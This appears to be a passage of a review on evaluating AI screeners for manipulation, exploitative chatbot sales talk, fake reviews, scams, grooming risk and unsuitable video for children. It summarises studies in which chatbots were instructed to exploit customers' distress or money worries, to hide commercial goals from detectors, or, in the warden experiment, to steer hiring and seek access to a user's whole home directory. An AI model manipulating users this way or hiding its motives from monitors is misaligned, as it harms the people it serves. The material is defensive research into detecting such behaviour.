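One of the study's topics was whether police should use live facial recognition in public places. A chatbot that mentions innocent people jailed after a false match is offering relevant evidence, but it is also frightening the reader, so sensible people could disagree about whether that is an appeal to fear.

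Experts then labelled a small sample from the harder set. Their agreement with the model, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic similar to kappa), was 0.15. Their agreement with the lay labellers was −0.046, slightly worse than chance. The paper suggests that the model has captured a more stable idea of manipulation than lay people have. This seems generous, because with so few examples the difference between the two alphas could easily be luck, and 0.15 is not much better than the best result for the model in Smith and colleagues' pilot, 0.106. The result also casts doubt on the 57.3%, which was based on labels from the lay people with whom the experts did not agree.

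The two studies therefore conflict much less than their headline figures suggest. Google DeepMind's judge did well when it had a short list of cues and clear examples. The replies in Smith and colleagues' study were probably subtler, since their chatbot used at most one tactic per reply and backed off when a user resisted. They had also made the manipulation less obvious after people in an early trial noticed it. When the Google DeepMind researchers removed the easy cases, their judge struggled too, and so did the humans.

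Screening assistants are therefore better suited to narrow questions. A user can reasonably expect good warnings about invented deadlines, at least blatant ones, but a warning about "manipulation" in general is a model's opinion on something even trained people often disagree about.

### Film dialogue and simulated customers

The source of the conversations also matters. Early test sets mostly used dialogue that was easy to collect. MentalManip (Wang and colleagues, 2024) has about 13,000 labels on film dialogue. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) lists it alongside sets built from courtroom transcripts and reality television. Screenwriters usually want the audience to notice manipulation, so a model that detects it in films may still miss subtler cases, such as a chatbot gently recommending the wrong insurance.

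Newer test sets use manipulation by chatbots. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) had 13 models each talk to a simulated user in 1,000 scenarios, and a model judge scored every conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies. The judge could read the chatbots' private reasoning as well as their replies, whereas a user's screening tool normally sees only the replies. Two of the strategies, flatly denying facts and doubling down, never appeared in the 13,000 conversations, so the test cannot show whether a judge would catch them.

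*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the more realistic case of a company's chatbot advising a customer. In its opening example, a customer who is very short of money asks an airline's chatbot to help choose between a $420 refund and a $150 travel voucher. The chatbot recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher instead, "considering how tight things are right now".

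They built the rest of their data the same way. For each of 540 everyday decisions, they repeatedly asked a model which of two options it would recommend, and kept the decision only if the model clearly preferred one. They then told the model to promote the other option, so any rise in recommendations for it had to be due to the instruction. The customer's message revealed one of four vulnerabilities (distress, lack of money, little knowledge of the subject, or nobody to talk to) or stated the opposite. Testing 15 models produced 619,600 replies. Fourteen of the models promoted the company's option, and 12 used the customer's distress or money worries to do it. The fifteenth, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the company's option in at most 2.1% of its replies.

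Two language models labelled all the replies. They judged whether each reply pushed the company's option, then checked every sentence for whether it used the customer's situation to push it. Two people also labelled 300 of the replies. Their agreement with each other had a kappa of 0.90 on whether a reply pushed the option, but only 0.69 on whether it exploited the customer. On the 252 replies where the two people agreed, the models' shared label matched theirs with a kappa of 0.89. That agreement is impressive, but the figure leaves out the replies that the people found hardest.

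### Training a detector for exploitative sales talk

Jiang and colleagues then tested whether other programs could separate exploitative replies from ordinary sales talk. Half of the replies were exploitative, so guessing would score 50%. Three small language models, given only a question about the reply, scored 52% to 53%. The larger commercial models GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.6-Flash scored about 62%. DeBERTa, a small model that the researchers trained on about 5,000 labelled replies, scored 79% from the reply alone and 83% when also given the customer's message.

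The untrained models probably did so badly because they gave one verdict on the whole reply, whereas the models that produced the labels, also untrained, had to check each sentence against a detailed definition. DeBERTa also had the advantage of learning from the same labellers whose answers it later had to match. Even so, the comparison suggests that the way the screening question is framed can matter more than the size of the model. A designer could improve a weak screener with little effort by making it check one sentence at a time.

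In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues kept the reply the same but replaced the customer's statement with its opposite, for example changing "Money is extremely tight for me right now" to "Money is not an issue for me right now". This changed the correct label in 4,226 cases. A detector given only the reply could do no better than chance on these cases, but DeBERTa reached 96% when given both sides. A browser extension that reads only the chatbot's words would therefore miss important evidence, although one that also reads the user's words has access to more of the user's private life.

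The trained detector missed more exploitative replies when the customer was vulnerable. It missed between 14% and 30% of them, depending on the kind of vulnerability, compared with between 3% and 16% when the customer had claimed to be calm, well informed or comfortably off. Jiang and colleagues suspect this is partly because sympathetic replies resemble manipulative ones. Both kinds of reply to someone short of money mention the shortage, so they share most of their words. They suggest flagging replies more readily when a customer reveals distress or money worries, which would catch more exploitation but also wrongly flag more kind replies.

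The detector also had trouble with vulnerabilities that were missing from its training. The researchers measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random exploitative reply higher than a random ordinary one (guessing would give 50%). It fell from 84% to 73% when they trained the detector on three vulnerabilities and tested it on the fourth. The drop may be due to the chatbots' tactics, which differed by vulnerability. They typically promised distressed customers relief, told poorer ones that the expense was really a saving, and offered lonely ones someone to rely on. A detector trained on all four vulnerabilities might well miss the approach a chatbot would use on someone who is grieving or seriously ill.

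By contrast, the AUROC fell by only about three points when another model paraphrased the replies and avoided telltale phrases such as "given your". A company would therefore have to do more than change a few words to evade this detector. But every test conversation was a single message and a single reply, in English and with an invented customer, whereas a real sales chat can spread the pressure over many replies.

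### Fake reviews

In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested whether people and models could tell machine-written product reviews from genuine ones. They first studied 1,000 genuine Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, then told ChatGPT o1 to imitate the reviewers' habits, including slang, uneven length and about five mistakes for every ten reviews. The final test had 25 genuine reviews and 25 machine-written ones.

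The 288 British adults who took the test were right 50.8% of the time, which is about chance. They caught 36% of the machine-written reviews and wrongly flagged 34% of the genuine ones. Their confidence averaged 67 out of 100 and was unrelated to their accuracy. Those familiar with language models did no better than the rest.

None of the seven language models exceeded 50% accuracy. On average they caught about 9% of the machine-written reviews and wrongly flagged about 17% of the genuine ones, so a review they flagged was more likely to be genuine than one picked at random. Grok-3 called every review genuine. ChatGPT o1, which had written the fakes, recognised one of them in 75 attempts. The models were also more confident than the people, at about 86 out of 100.

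People and models made different mistakes. People often mistook enthusiastic genuine reviews for fakes and were easily fooled by fake complaints. The models were more likely to accept genuine reviews when they were long, which suggests that they treated length as a sign of honesty. Someone who knew this could post long, negative fake reviews of a competitor and have a good chance of fooling both people and models.

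These models date from early 2025, and current ones are far better at both detecting and writing fakes. The test was also small. It is still a useful warning because the models failed, with great confidence, at a task that looks easy for them.

The test also measures whether a machine wrote a review, which is not quite the same as whether the review is honest. A perfect detector of machine writing would flag a satisfied customer who asked a chatbot to tidy up her review, but would miss a person who accepted $10 to praise a kettle he had never seen. Meng and colleagues conclude that review sites need trustworthy proof of purchase. This would help in both cases, because it would show that the customer had bought the kettle and that the paid writer had not, unless the seller had also paid for the kettle.

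### Scam messages

Scams give a text screener more evidence than reviews do, because the sender eventually has to ask for something. A request for a password, a security code or payment in gift cards is suspicious however polite the message is, so a model can look for the request without judging whether the tone is manipulative.

The wording of a message may not show whether it is a scam. A bank's genuine fraud alert is urgent and alarming and asks the customer to act, and a scammer can copy it word for word, changing only the link or phone number. A screener that reads only the words has to treat both messages the same way. If it flags them, the customer may ignore a real theft from her account, and if it passes them, she may give her password to a criminal. To tell them apart, the software needs to check the web address, the phone number or the sender's account.

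A fair test of a scam detector should therefore include many legitimate messages that resemble scams, such as fraud alerts, overdue bills and a text from a daughter's new number. Easy messages, such as newsletters and lunch plans, will make almost any detector look good, just as images without people did for KidsNanny. Test designers should report false alarms on the difficult legitimate messages separately, because wrongly flagging a bank alert harms the reader much more than wrongly flagging a newsletter.

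### Why grooming is hard to detect

In grooming, an adult builds a child's trust in order to sexually abuse them. It usually takes time, and much of it looks innocent. The adult may compliment the child, brag, ask about the child's family and suggest keeping the friendship secret before saying anything sexual. Any one of these messages could come from a harmless friend, such as a teenager who writes "don't tell Mum" while planning a surprise party.

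Researchers also have few chats with real victims to study. Many of the conversations they use come from stings, in which a police officer or a volunteer adult decoy pretends to be a child. A decoy understands the situation and usually wants evidence, whereas a child may be confused, flattered or frightened. Bihani and Rayz (2025), in *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification*, found that words missing from their models' vocabulary, such as misspellings and abbreviations, made up about 31% of the words in chats with decoys, 27% in chats with police officers and 21% in chats with real victims. Training a model on decoy chats may therefore expose it to more odd spelling than real victims' chats contain.

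An earlier study by the same group, Bihani, Ringenberg and Rayz (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory*, tried to estimate how serious a short piece of chat was. Human labellers had looked for 12 strategies, including coercion, secrecy, compliments, requests for images and questions about sexual history. Each strategy received a score *s* of 0 if it was absent, 0.5 if it was partly present and 1 if it was fully present. The risk was simply the total:

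risk = *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₁₂

The score treats all strategies as equally serious. A compliment adds as much as a request for a picture, so the score is easy to calculate but a questionable measure of danger.

The researchers trained SBERT, a small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers, to predict the total number of strategies from three consecutive messages. They trained and tested it separately on chats with police officers, victims and decoys, and sorted the results into moderate, significant and severe risk. The errors were by far the largest at severe risk. In victims' chats, the mean squared error was about 1.3 at moderate risk and 9.1 at severe risk. The square root of 9.1 is about 3, so the model was typically wrong by around three strategies. That is a large error, because Bihani and Rayz found that no excerpt in their data had more than five strategies at once.

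The model mostly erred by scoring dangerous chats too low. When the researchers read the misjudged chats, they often found indirect language and nothing sexually explicit. The training method probably contributes to the low scores, because a model trained to minimise squared error tends to avoid extreme predictions when extreme cases are rare. Whatever the cause, a parent using the software would get an underestimate of the risk in the most serious conversations.

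Bihani and colleagues' claim that the model trained on victims' chats did worse than those trained on sting chats holds only at severe risk. Over all the chats, that model's error was 3.4, compared with 3.2 for the model trained on decoys' chats and 3.6 for the one trained on police officers' chats.

### What the grooming scores leave open

The follow-up by Bihani and Rayz used three small models, excerpts of four messages and the same three levels of risk. This time the models chose a level instead of predicting a number. The table gives the range of F1 scores across the three models.

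| Level of risk | Police officers | Real victims | Adult decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.83–0.84 | 0.89–0.90 | 0.83–0.86 |
| Significant | 0.46–0.49 | 0.39–0.43 | 0.26–0.27 |
| Severe | 0.53–0.82 | 0.68–0.74 | 0.67–0.71 |

The 0.53 is probably a misprint, since that model's overall score of 0.70 would require about 0.80. Apart from that figure, the models recognised the lowest level well and did badly in the middle, where they can confuse a chat with one from the level above or below. Bihani and Rayz blame indirect language and coded spelling. That would fit the especially poor results for decoys, whose chats had the most unfamiliar words.

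The boundaries between the levels are less clear. Both papers assign levels with overlapping "fuzzy" categories, and a chat has to reach a value of 0.5 to enter one. But the printed formula never gives a value above 0.4 for the two higher levels, so as written it would leave both empty. The researchers must have used something slightly different. The comparison between low and high risk still makes sense, but the labels "significant" and "severe" are not reliable as precise degrees of danger.

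A more serious limitation is that every conversation came from a known case of grooming or a sting. The tests included no ordinary chats, such as two 13-year-olds gossiping, a football coach arranging a lift or an uncle asking about school. They therefore give no false-alarm rate for such chats, which is the figure a family would need most. Wrongly flagging a coach or an uncle for grooming could do lasting damage, even if someone corrects the mistake the next day.

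Both papers warn against training a model on sting chats with decoys and then using it to protect real children. The worry is sensible, but neither study tests it directly, because each model was tested on the same kind of chat it was trained on. A direct test would train a model on chats with decoys and test it on chats with real victims.

Finally, these small models read only three or four messages at a time, so they could not detect that an adult had spent three weeks moving the conversation from homework to secrets. A current large language model could read the whole conversation and might understand indirect language much better, so the low scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

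### Rare harms and hidden motives

All of these test sets contain far more harmful content than an ordinary inbox does. Half of Meng and colleagues' reviews were fake, and Jiang and colleagues balanced most of their tests in the same way. But Meng and colleagues cite a British government study that found at least one in ten reviews on shopping platforms was probably fake. If one in ten were fake, about 10% of the reviews their human participants flagged would be fake, the same share as if they had picked at random.

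Even with Google DeepMind's judge, only about 17% of flags for a given cue would be correct if one reply in a hundred contained that cue and the judge performed as it did on the clear examples. Jiang and colleagues ran one test with a more natural mix, in which 9.1% of replies were exploitative. Their best detectors' precision, averaged over all levels of recall, was 67% to 69%. That could be enough for an unobtrusive note beside a sales chat, but it would be a weak basis for blocking the chat or reporting the company.

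Some facts are also missing from the text. Jiang and colleagues tested whether a detector could tell when a chatbot's push came from a company's secret instruction rather than the model's own habits. When the instruction was open, the detector's AUROC was above 93%. When the company told the chatbot to hide its goal and sound neutral, it fell to 61% for familiar models and 53% for unfamiliar ones. Two people trying the same task on 50 replies were right 56% and 66% of the time. Adding examples of hidden goals to the training data raised the detector's AUROC on unfamiliar models to 84%, so the replies do contain some traces of the motive.

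A screener can often do its job without knowing the motive. The same detectors recognised exploitative replies about as well when the goal was hidden as when it was open. A customer can benefit from a note that the chatbot is using her money worries to sell her something, whoever is responsible. A regulator who wants to fine the company needs to know more. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require companies to register their chatbots' commercial goals.

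### Whether detected manipulation changes minds

A screener that recognises manipulative language might still be bad at telling when someone is being influenced. Shen and colleagues tested this with 1,035 adults in the United States and Britain. Each participant asked a chatbot an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and talked to it for at least five turns. Some chatbots had a hidden goal, either harmful or beneficial, and others had none. Participants rated how much they agreed with a related statement, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation.

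The researchers then had GPT-4o score the conversations with prompts from four earlier projects on manipulation and persuasion. The scores barely correlated with how far people's beliefs had moved. The correlation was −0.022 for the MentalManip prompt. The only clear exception was a general rating of persuasiveness, which still had a weak correlation of 0.137. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* similarly found that a model that used manipulative cues more often was not consistently better at changing people's minds.

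The detectors can still be useful, because an attempt to deceive someone is objectionable even if it fails, and many people would want to know about it. But designers should not use a manipulation score to judge whether a user is in danger. A calm, factual but one-sided answer could score low and still change someone's mind.

GPT-4o did better when Shen and colleagues asked it to predict each person's final rating directly. Its predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.46, and its average error was about 14 points. Adding information about the participant's personality and background did not help. Such predictions might eventually help a screener decide when to interrupt, but the study cannot show whether interrupting would help, because no participant received a warning.

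## Tests on images and video: can a model judge what is unsuitable for a child?

Software that screens pictures and videos for children may have to detect prohibited content, such as nudity or gore, as Apple's filter for nude photos on children's phones does. It may also have to judge whether something would harm a child of a particular age. A cartoon rabbit that jumps off a roof and lands smiling breaks no rule against gore, but a four-year-old might copy it. Because suitability depends on the child as well as the content, people disagree about it more than about prohibited content, and a model's score for judging it is harder to interpret.

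### Spotting prohibited images

Panchal and colleagues tested KidsNanny on only one kind of prohibited content, sexual images. Its image classifier and object detector together judged 80.3% of the 1,054 images correctly, taking 11.7 milliseconds per image. Adding the text reader and the language model increased the time to 120 milliseconds and raised accuracy to 81.4%, a gain of 12 images, with ten fewer false alarms and two fewer misses.

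The gain is small partly because the language model never receives the picture. The model should help most when the harm is in the words, such as a sexual invitation printed over an innocent photo. The test set had 44 images of roughly this kind, 25 of them unsafe. KidsNanny caught all 25 but also flagged 8 of the 19 safe images. Two rival models that process the picture directly caught 21 and 14 of the unsafe images.

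Google's ShieldGemma 2, one of the rivals, caught 94% of the unsafe images in the full set, but its precision of 65% was no better than that of a program that flagged everything. Some of its figures also work out to 44 misses in the full set but 93 in one part of it, so at least one figure must be wrong if the settings were the same. KidsNanny's developers ran all these tests themselves and keep their model private, so outsiders can't repeat the tests.

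### Why designers chain a cheap model and a costly one

KidsNanny's language model runs only when the classifier finds an image suspicious or unclear, or when the image contains text. Most holiday photos therefore need only the fast check. The average time is:

average time = cheap model's time + share passed on × costly model's time

If KidsNanny passed on a tenth of a child's images, the average would be about 23 milliseconds instead of 120.

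A large platform can use a big model only if it makes this saving. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain that TikTok built for this reason. The cheaper part compares each new video with a bank of known high-risk videos and sends only those that resemble one to the large model. This removed 97.5% of the traffic and cut the computing cost to 1.5% of the cost of running the large model on every video.

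The chain also misses any harmful video that either model misses. If the cheap model forwards 90% of harmful videos and the expensive one recognises 90% of those, the chain catches only 81%. A new kind of harmful video is a particular problem because it may resemble nothing in the bank.

*UNIVID* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system from ByteDance, the company that created TikTok. One model writes a short description of each video, including details that might break the platform's rules. Other parts of the system use the description to find risky videos, and human moderators can read it too. Producing the descriptions costs about $180 per million videos, compared with more than $3,000 for the commercial models the researchers tested. The system can also learn to recognise a new fad from fewer than 50 examples. In a simulated test on a trend of dangerous behaviour at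 schools, adding the describing model's output raised recall from 57% to 87%. Learning from so few examples is useful for protecting children, because a dangerous challenge can spread before anyone has collected thousands.

### Judging what could harm a young child

In *Child-Oriented AIGC Video Risk Reviewing*, Mi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the harder task of judging suitability. ("AIGC" stands for AI-generated content.) They built CAVSR, a collection of 605 AI-generated videos with child-related tags from TikTok, YouTube and the Chinese app RedNote. Three experts in child education drew up 26 risk labels in six broad categories for children aged about three to six. The labels include horror, dangerous behaviour that children might imitate, missing safety cues and confusing logic. The experts labelled every video independently, then discussed their disagreements to reach a consensus.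 Distorted bodies, a typical fault of AI-made video, were among the most common risks.

The researchers also built a screener in which one multimodal model plays four roles, which they call agents:

1. The vision agent receives 64 evenly spaced frames and writes a rough description of the characters, the action and anything suspicious.
2. The question agent looks up the experts' written rules and similar past cases, then writes questions that the frames can answer. For example, it might ask whether anyone in the video is standing close to a fire.
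3. The vision agent answers the questions from the frames.
4. The review agent checks whether the answers cover the main risks. If they don't, it suggests what to ask next, and the software repeats the questioning.
5. The summary agent compares the collected answers with the experts' rules and writes a report for parents or teachers, with the risks it found and their possible effects on a child.

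The software then saves the description, the most useful questions and the conclusion to guide later reviews, so a wrong conclusion might cause errors in those reviews too.

The table gives each model's F1 score, calculated over all the labels together. Mi and colleagues publish only these overall results, so readers can't compare how well the models did on, say, frightening content and false lessons.

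| Model | 26 labels | 6 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B in four roles | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B alone | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B in four roles | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| GLM-4.6V-flash alone | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Gemini-3-Flash alone | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The four roles helped both Qwen models a lot, and a model small enough to run on a single graphics card outperformed GPT-4o. Gemini-3-Flash, a commercial Google model, still did better without them. The models were weak on rare risks. When each of the 26 labels counted equally, however rare, the best four-role version scored only 0.27 and Gemini-3-Flash 0.35.

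Mi and colleagues credit the repeated questioning with most of the improvement. That is fair for the 26 labels, where Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.36 with the experts' rules alone and 0.45 with rules and questioning. For the six broad categories, however, the rules alone raised its score from 0.42 to 0.68, and questioning added less than 0.02. A parent who only needs to know the general type of risk could therefore get nearly all the benefit from good written rules, with far less computing.

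The screener missed a disturbing detail in one video because it appeared only for a moment and the sampled frames did not capture it properly. In another video, it treated a cartoon pig's stiff walk as abnormal behaviour, while the same model without the four roles did not. The researchers attribute this second error to the question agent's strong tendency to look for risks. Repeatedly checking videos for risks will sometimes produce false alarms on harmless ones, and parents can't tell from the overall scores how often this would happen with ordinary cartoons.

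The labels are also predictions, because the experts judged what might harm a young child and the study did not measure how any child reacted. A two-headed cat could confuse one three-year-old and delight another. The scores therefore measure agreement with three specialists, which is useful but is not a measure of harm.

### Checking TikTok feeds in three countries

In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) tested models on videos from ordinary feeds, then used the best model to estimate how much harmful content TikTok shows. They ran 36 accounts in France, Italy and Sweden for fictional users aged 13, 16, 19 or 40. They collected 36,971 different videos by scrolling and by searching for terms such as "nudity", "casino" and "tobacco".

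To choose a model, the researchers drew 300 videos at random, 25 for each combination of country and age. Two native speakers per country labelled them for 13 kinds of harm based on TikTok's guidelines. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-VL-32B and Mistral Large 3 then judged the same videos.

Gemini did best when it received eight frames, the caption and a transcript of the sound, with a kappa of 0.42. Without the frames, its kappa was 0.17, so the pictures mattered. With the complete video file it reached 0.38, at about twice the cost. Gemini received no caption with the video file, so this does not prove that eight frames are better than a whole video. No other model exceeded 0.29.

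A kappa of 0.42 is a modest result. Of the 290 videos that Gemini managed to judge, 100 were harmful. It caught 52 of these, so if a parent used it as a filter, nearly half of the harmful videos would get through. It also wrongly flagged 24 of the 190 harmless ones, for a precision of 68%.

The human labellers also found the task hard. Before discussing their answers, the two labellers in each country agreed on 80.3% of the videos overall (kappa 0.54). Kappa was highest in Italy (0.65) and lowest in France (0.42). Gemini also did best in Italy and worst in France. Saffari and Pierri suspect that the less consistent French labels explain much of Gemini's low score there.

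Agreement was worse on the kind of harm. For the 52 videos that both Gemini and the labellers considered harmful, Gemini's category matched the labellers' main choice in only 15, or 29%. Also counting matches with their second choice raises this to 28, or 54%. Most of the mismatches were between similar categories, such as nudity and sexually suggestive content. These mismatches make little difference to a filter that blocks everything harmful, but they would matter to a parent who wants to let a 16-year-old see suggestive dancing but not nudity.

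Models can look far better on narrower questions. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 1,500 videos for Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid unwanted content. The best model reached an F1 score of 0.91, compared with 0.98 for professional reviewers. Gemini scored 0.59 in the TikTok audit. The Zefr test used yes-or-no questions, such as whether a video features alcohol, and more than half of the videos had the content in question. A third of the test was about whether a video is made for children, not whether it is suitable for them.

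### How misses and refusals affect the TikTok estimates

Gemini judged only a sample of the audit's videos, and 5,227 of its verdicts were usable. It flagged 27.0% of the videos in France, 28.0% in Sweden and 35.5% in Italy. The share was higher in searches for the risky terms. On the 13-year-olds' accounts, Gemini flagged between 37% and 43% of the results, and TikTok showed no visible warning.

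These figures are probably too low, because Gemini missed twice as many harmful videos as it wrongly flagged harmless ones. Saffari and Pierri suggest a correction:

estimated harmful share = flagged share × precision / recall

The correction multiplies the estimate by about 1.5 for France, where precision was 50% and recall 33%, by 1.34 for Italy and by 1.21 for Sweden. The corrected national figures are roughly 41% for France, 48% for Italy and 34% for Sweden. Italy's lead barely changes at the younger ages, but France overtakes Italy among the 40-year-olds' accounts.

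The correction assumes that Gemini makes mistakes at the same rate in every feed, which cannot be right. Gemini wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless videos in the labelled set, but it flagged only 7% of all the videos that appeared before a search on the 19-year-olds' accounts in France and Italy. Even if all of those flags were wrong, the false-alarm rate on these accounts would be well below 13%. The corrected figures are therefore rough, and so is the finding that searching multiplied harmful content by up to 7.5. The starting figures for the largest increases are based on about 100 videos each, so a few wrong flags would change them a lot.

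Google's safety filter blocked Gemini from judging about 1.1% of the videos. It blocked about 4.8% of the videos found by searching for nudity and 2.6% of those found by searching for sexually suggestive content, but almost none of those for gambling or drugs. The audit therefore undercounts the most explicit material. The effect on the totals is small, since counting every refusal and unreadable answer as harmful would raise the national figures by at most 1.5 percentage points.

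The same refusals could do more damage in a child's filter. If the software treats a missing answer as "no flag", it will show the child some of the most explicit videos, which the model refused to assess because of their content. A sensible design would hide anything the model refuses to judge until an adult has checked it. Refusals can also be much more common than in the audit. Yang and colleagues found that commercial models refused to describe 12.9% of cases in a test made up mostly of harmful videos.

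The accounts also scrolled on after a second at most, whereas a teenager lingers on some videos, and TikTok adjusts the feed accordingly. The audit is good evidence that TikTok can show such material to a 13-year-old's account, but weaker evidence about how much of it a real 13-year-old sees.

### False alarms on harmless images

Unlike the audited version of Gemini, which flagged too little, other models flag far too much. Google's report on its own screener, *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), includes a test on about 500 artificial images, roughly a third of them violent. GPT-4o mini flagged every violent image, but it also flagged about 70% of the rest, so its precision was only 40%. ShieldGemma 2 did much better, with 80% precision and 90% recall. But Google wrote the test's policy, made the images and trained ShieldGemma 2 on the same policy, which gave its model an advantage.

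Large platforms overblock too. ByteDance calls this "overkill", and in simulated tests by Yang and colleagues, their new system reduced it from 35.4% to 22.3%. These figures are presumably the share of removals that were mistaken, because the system removes less than 2% of all videos.

Some false alarms come from a single misleading word. All six models in Levi and colleagues' study classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction under drugs, alcohol and tobacco. Two of them did the same with a video titled "grass dealer", which was about a lawn-care company. The models also did worse in languages other than English. A Japanese health video is therefore harder to classify, both because it has to mention what it warns about and because the models are less reliable in Japanese.

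LGBTQ material may face a similar problem. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants examined a hypothetical model that removes "sexually explicit" images. They argued that such models can associate queer people with sex whatever the context, and so remove harmless posts by drag performers and transgender creators. They also worried that young people would lose contact with online communities they depend on. GoGuardian's record of flagging sexual-health pages makes these concerns plausible, but four people's opinions cannot show how often such removals happen.

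None of the tests of KidsNanny, CAVSR and the TikTok feeds gives a separate false-alarm rate for health information, sex education or LGBTQ material. For a fair test, researchers could show a model pairs of nearly identical photos of couples kissing, one of a man and a woman and the other of two men, and count how often it flags only one. They could also pair a video on checking for breast cancer with an erotic video that has a similar amount of nudity. Without such tests, researchers could miss that a filter with a good overall score blocks most of the material a worried 14-year-old needs.

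### Whose standard the model should meet

The same model can have very different error rates depending on its instructions and how the test pictures are labelled. Google tested LlavaGuard, another image screener, on pictures from UnsafeBench, which KidsNanny's developers also used. LlavaGuard wrongly flagged 87% of the non-violent pictures as violent with its original instructions, and 60% with Google's policy in its prompt. Google had also relabelled the pictures under its own policy, which left far fewer of them "unsafe", so a flag that was correct under the original labels could count as a false alarm under Google's.

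Personal background also affects what people consider harmful, though usually only slightly. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), people rated AI-generated images for harm to themselves and to others. The probability that a randomly chosen woman rated harm to herself higher than a randomly chosen man rated harm to himself was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The largest gap was between Black and White raters, at 0.57. For harm to others, these gaps shrank to 0.52 and 0.53. *Just a strange pic* (2025) also found higher average scores from women, and suggests that people may be more sensitive to kinds of images that more often show people like them.

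People can disagree much more sharply about a single image. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) gives the example of a picture generated from the prompt "A person with schizophrenia". Raters were grouped by ethnicity, age and gender. Some groups scored the picture as mostly not harmful and others as completely harmful, so no single label would satisfy everyone. These groups probably had very few members, so the differences may be personal rather than cultural.

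Age makes a bigger difference. TikTok bans some content for everybody and restricts other content, such as gambling and sexually suggestive videos, to adults. Saffari and Pierri's headline figures count both kinds as harmful, whatever the account's age. The most alarming figure is for the 19-year-olds' accounts in Italy, where Gemini flagged 48.6% of the videos shown during ordinary scrolling. But 45.9 percentage points of that came from categories that TikTok allows adults to watch, so the feed is much less worrying for them than it would be for a 13-year-old. Only 2.7 points came from content banned for everyone.

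Families also differ in what they consider unsuitable. One parent may turn off a nature film before the lion catches the zebra, while another watches it with the child and talks about it. YouthCare's adjustable settings allow for this, but a test with one official answer per video can match only one of these parents' judgments.

Some of the measured error is therefore disagreement about the standard. In the TikTok audit, the human labellers initially disagreed with each other on about 20% of the videos, and Gemini disagreed with their final answers on about 25%. A better model could not remove all of that 25% without knowing whose standard to apply. Other errors are plain mistakes, such as labelling a lawn-care video as being about drugs. Researchers could distinguish the two by scoring a model separately on the videos where the labellers agreed from the start (241 of the 300 in the audit)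 and on those where they disagreed.

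## Experiments with adults who are warned or filtered

A screener can label messages accurately and still fail to protect people if they ignore its warnings. Its false alarms can also do harm when people act on them. Researchers test how people respond by showing warnings to a randomly chosen group of participants and comparing what they believe or decide with a group that sees no warnings.

People seem to need some help recognising manipulation by chatbots. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral, in eleven scenarios. The participants readily noticed false claims of authority and prying questions, but they often missed flattery and other tactics that resemble ordinary politeness. Some recognised the manipulation and preferred it anyway because they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining.

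### The warden experiment

The investment chat with the dishonest broker was one of four tasks in the warden experiment. In the others, participants chose between two job candidates with an AI consultant, decided which folders a coding assistant could use, and picked a bold or a safe business plan to present to a board. Each of the 120 participants did all four tasks in random order. The AI had a hidden goal in two of the tasks, such as getting the weaker candidate hired or gaining access to all the files in the person's home directory, and gave honest help in the other two. A randomly chosen group of participants had a warden in all four tasks.

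People made the choice the manipulative AI was steering them toward in 65.4% of conversations without a warden and 30.4% with one, a drop of 35 percentage points. The drop measures the warden's value better than either rate alone, because some people would have picked the bold plan or the high-fee fund without any pressure.

The drop was 45 points for the investment, 39 for file access, 38 for the board plan and only 19 for hiring, which could be due to chance. The figures for single tasks are rough because each task had only about 60 manipulative conversations, split between people with and without a warden. But it makes sense that hiring was the hardest. The warden could remind investors of a calculation they had already done, and point out that a simple website project does not require access to someone's entire home directory. Hiring offers no such check, because even the weaker candidate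 has real strengths that a dishonest adviser can talk up.

### What false alarms did to honest advice

When the AI was honest, participants with a warden made the right decision 8.6 points less often than those without one. Most of this drop came from the hiring and investment tasks. An honest hiring consultant has to discuss each candidate's weaknesses, and the warden too often treated this as an attempt to steer the user.

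In the investment task, the warden made some participants who were already worried about the worst possible result more cautious, by suggesting that the honest broker's focus on the best average payoff might be manipulative. Yet when the broker was dishonest, the warden had told a participant to keep comparing average payoffs. It seems to have cast doubt on whatever the broker promoted, without checking whether the broker was right. A warden that first worked out which fund was best could have avoided this mistake.

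The false alarms did less damage in the other tasks. Participants with a warden were less willing to let the honest coding assistant into a folder, but they usually offered to upload the file it needed or paste in the text, so the work could continue. In the board task, participants with a warden chose the better plan more often even when the AI was honest. The 8.6-point figure averages these very different results and comes from only about 240 honest conversations, so the true effect could be several points larger or close to zero.

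### Simulated conversations

To test more situations, Wachowiak and colleagues replaced the human participants with language models that played people with various personalities. They ran 16,212 conversations across 14 scenarios. In one, a sales representative pushes a charity to buy a premium plan it does not need. In another, a senior doctor presses a hospital administrator to put a board member's spouse ahead of other patients.

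Manipulators succeeded in 34.7% of the simulated conversations without a warden and 12.3% of those with one. The warden also lowered honest AIs' success rate by 14.8 percentage points, considerably more than in the experiment with people.

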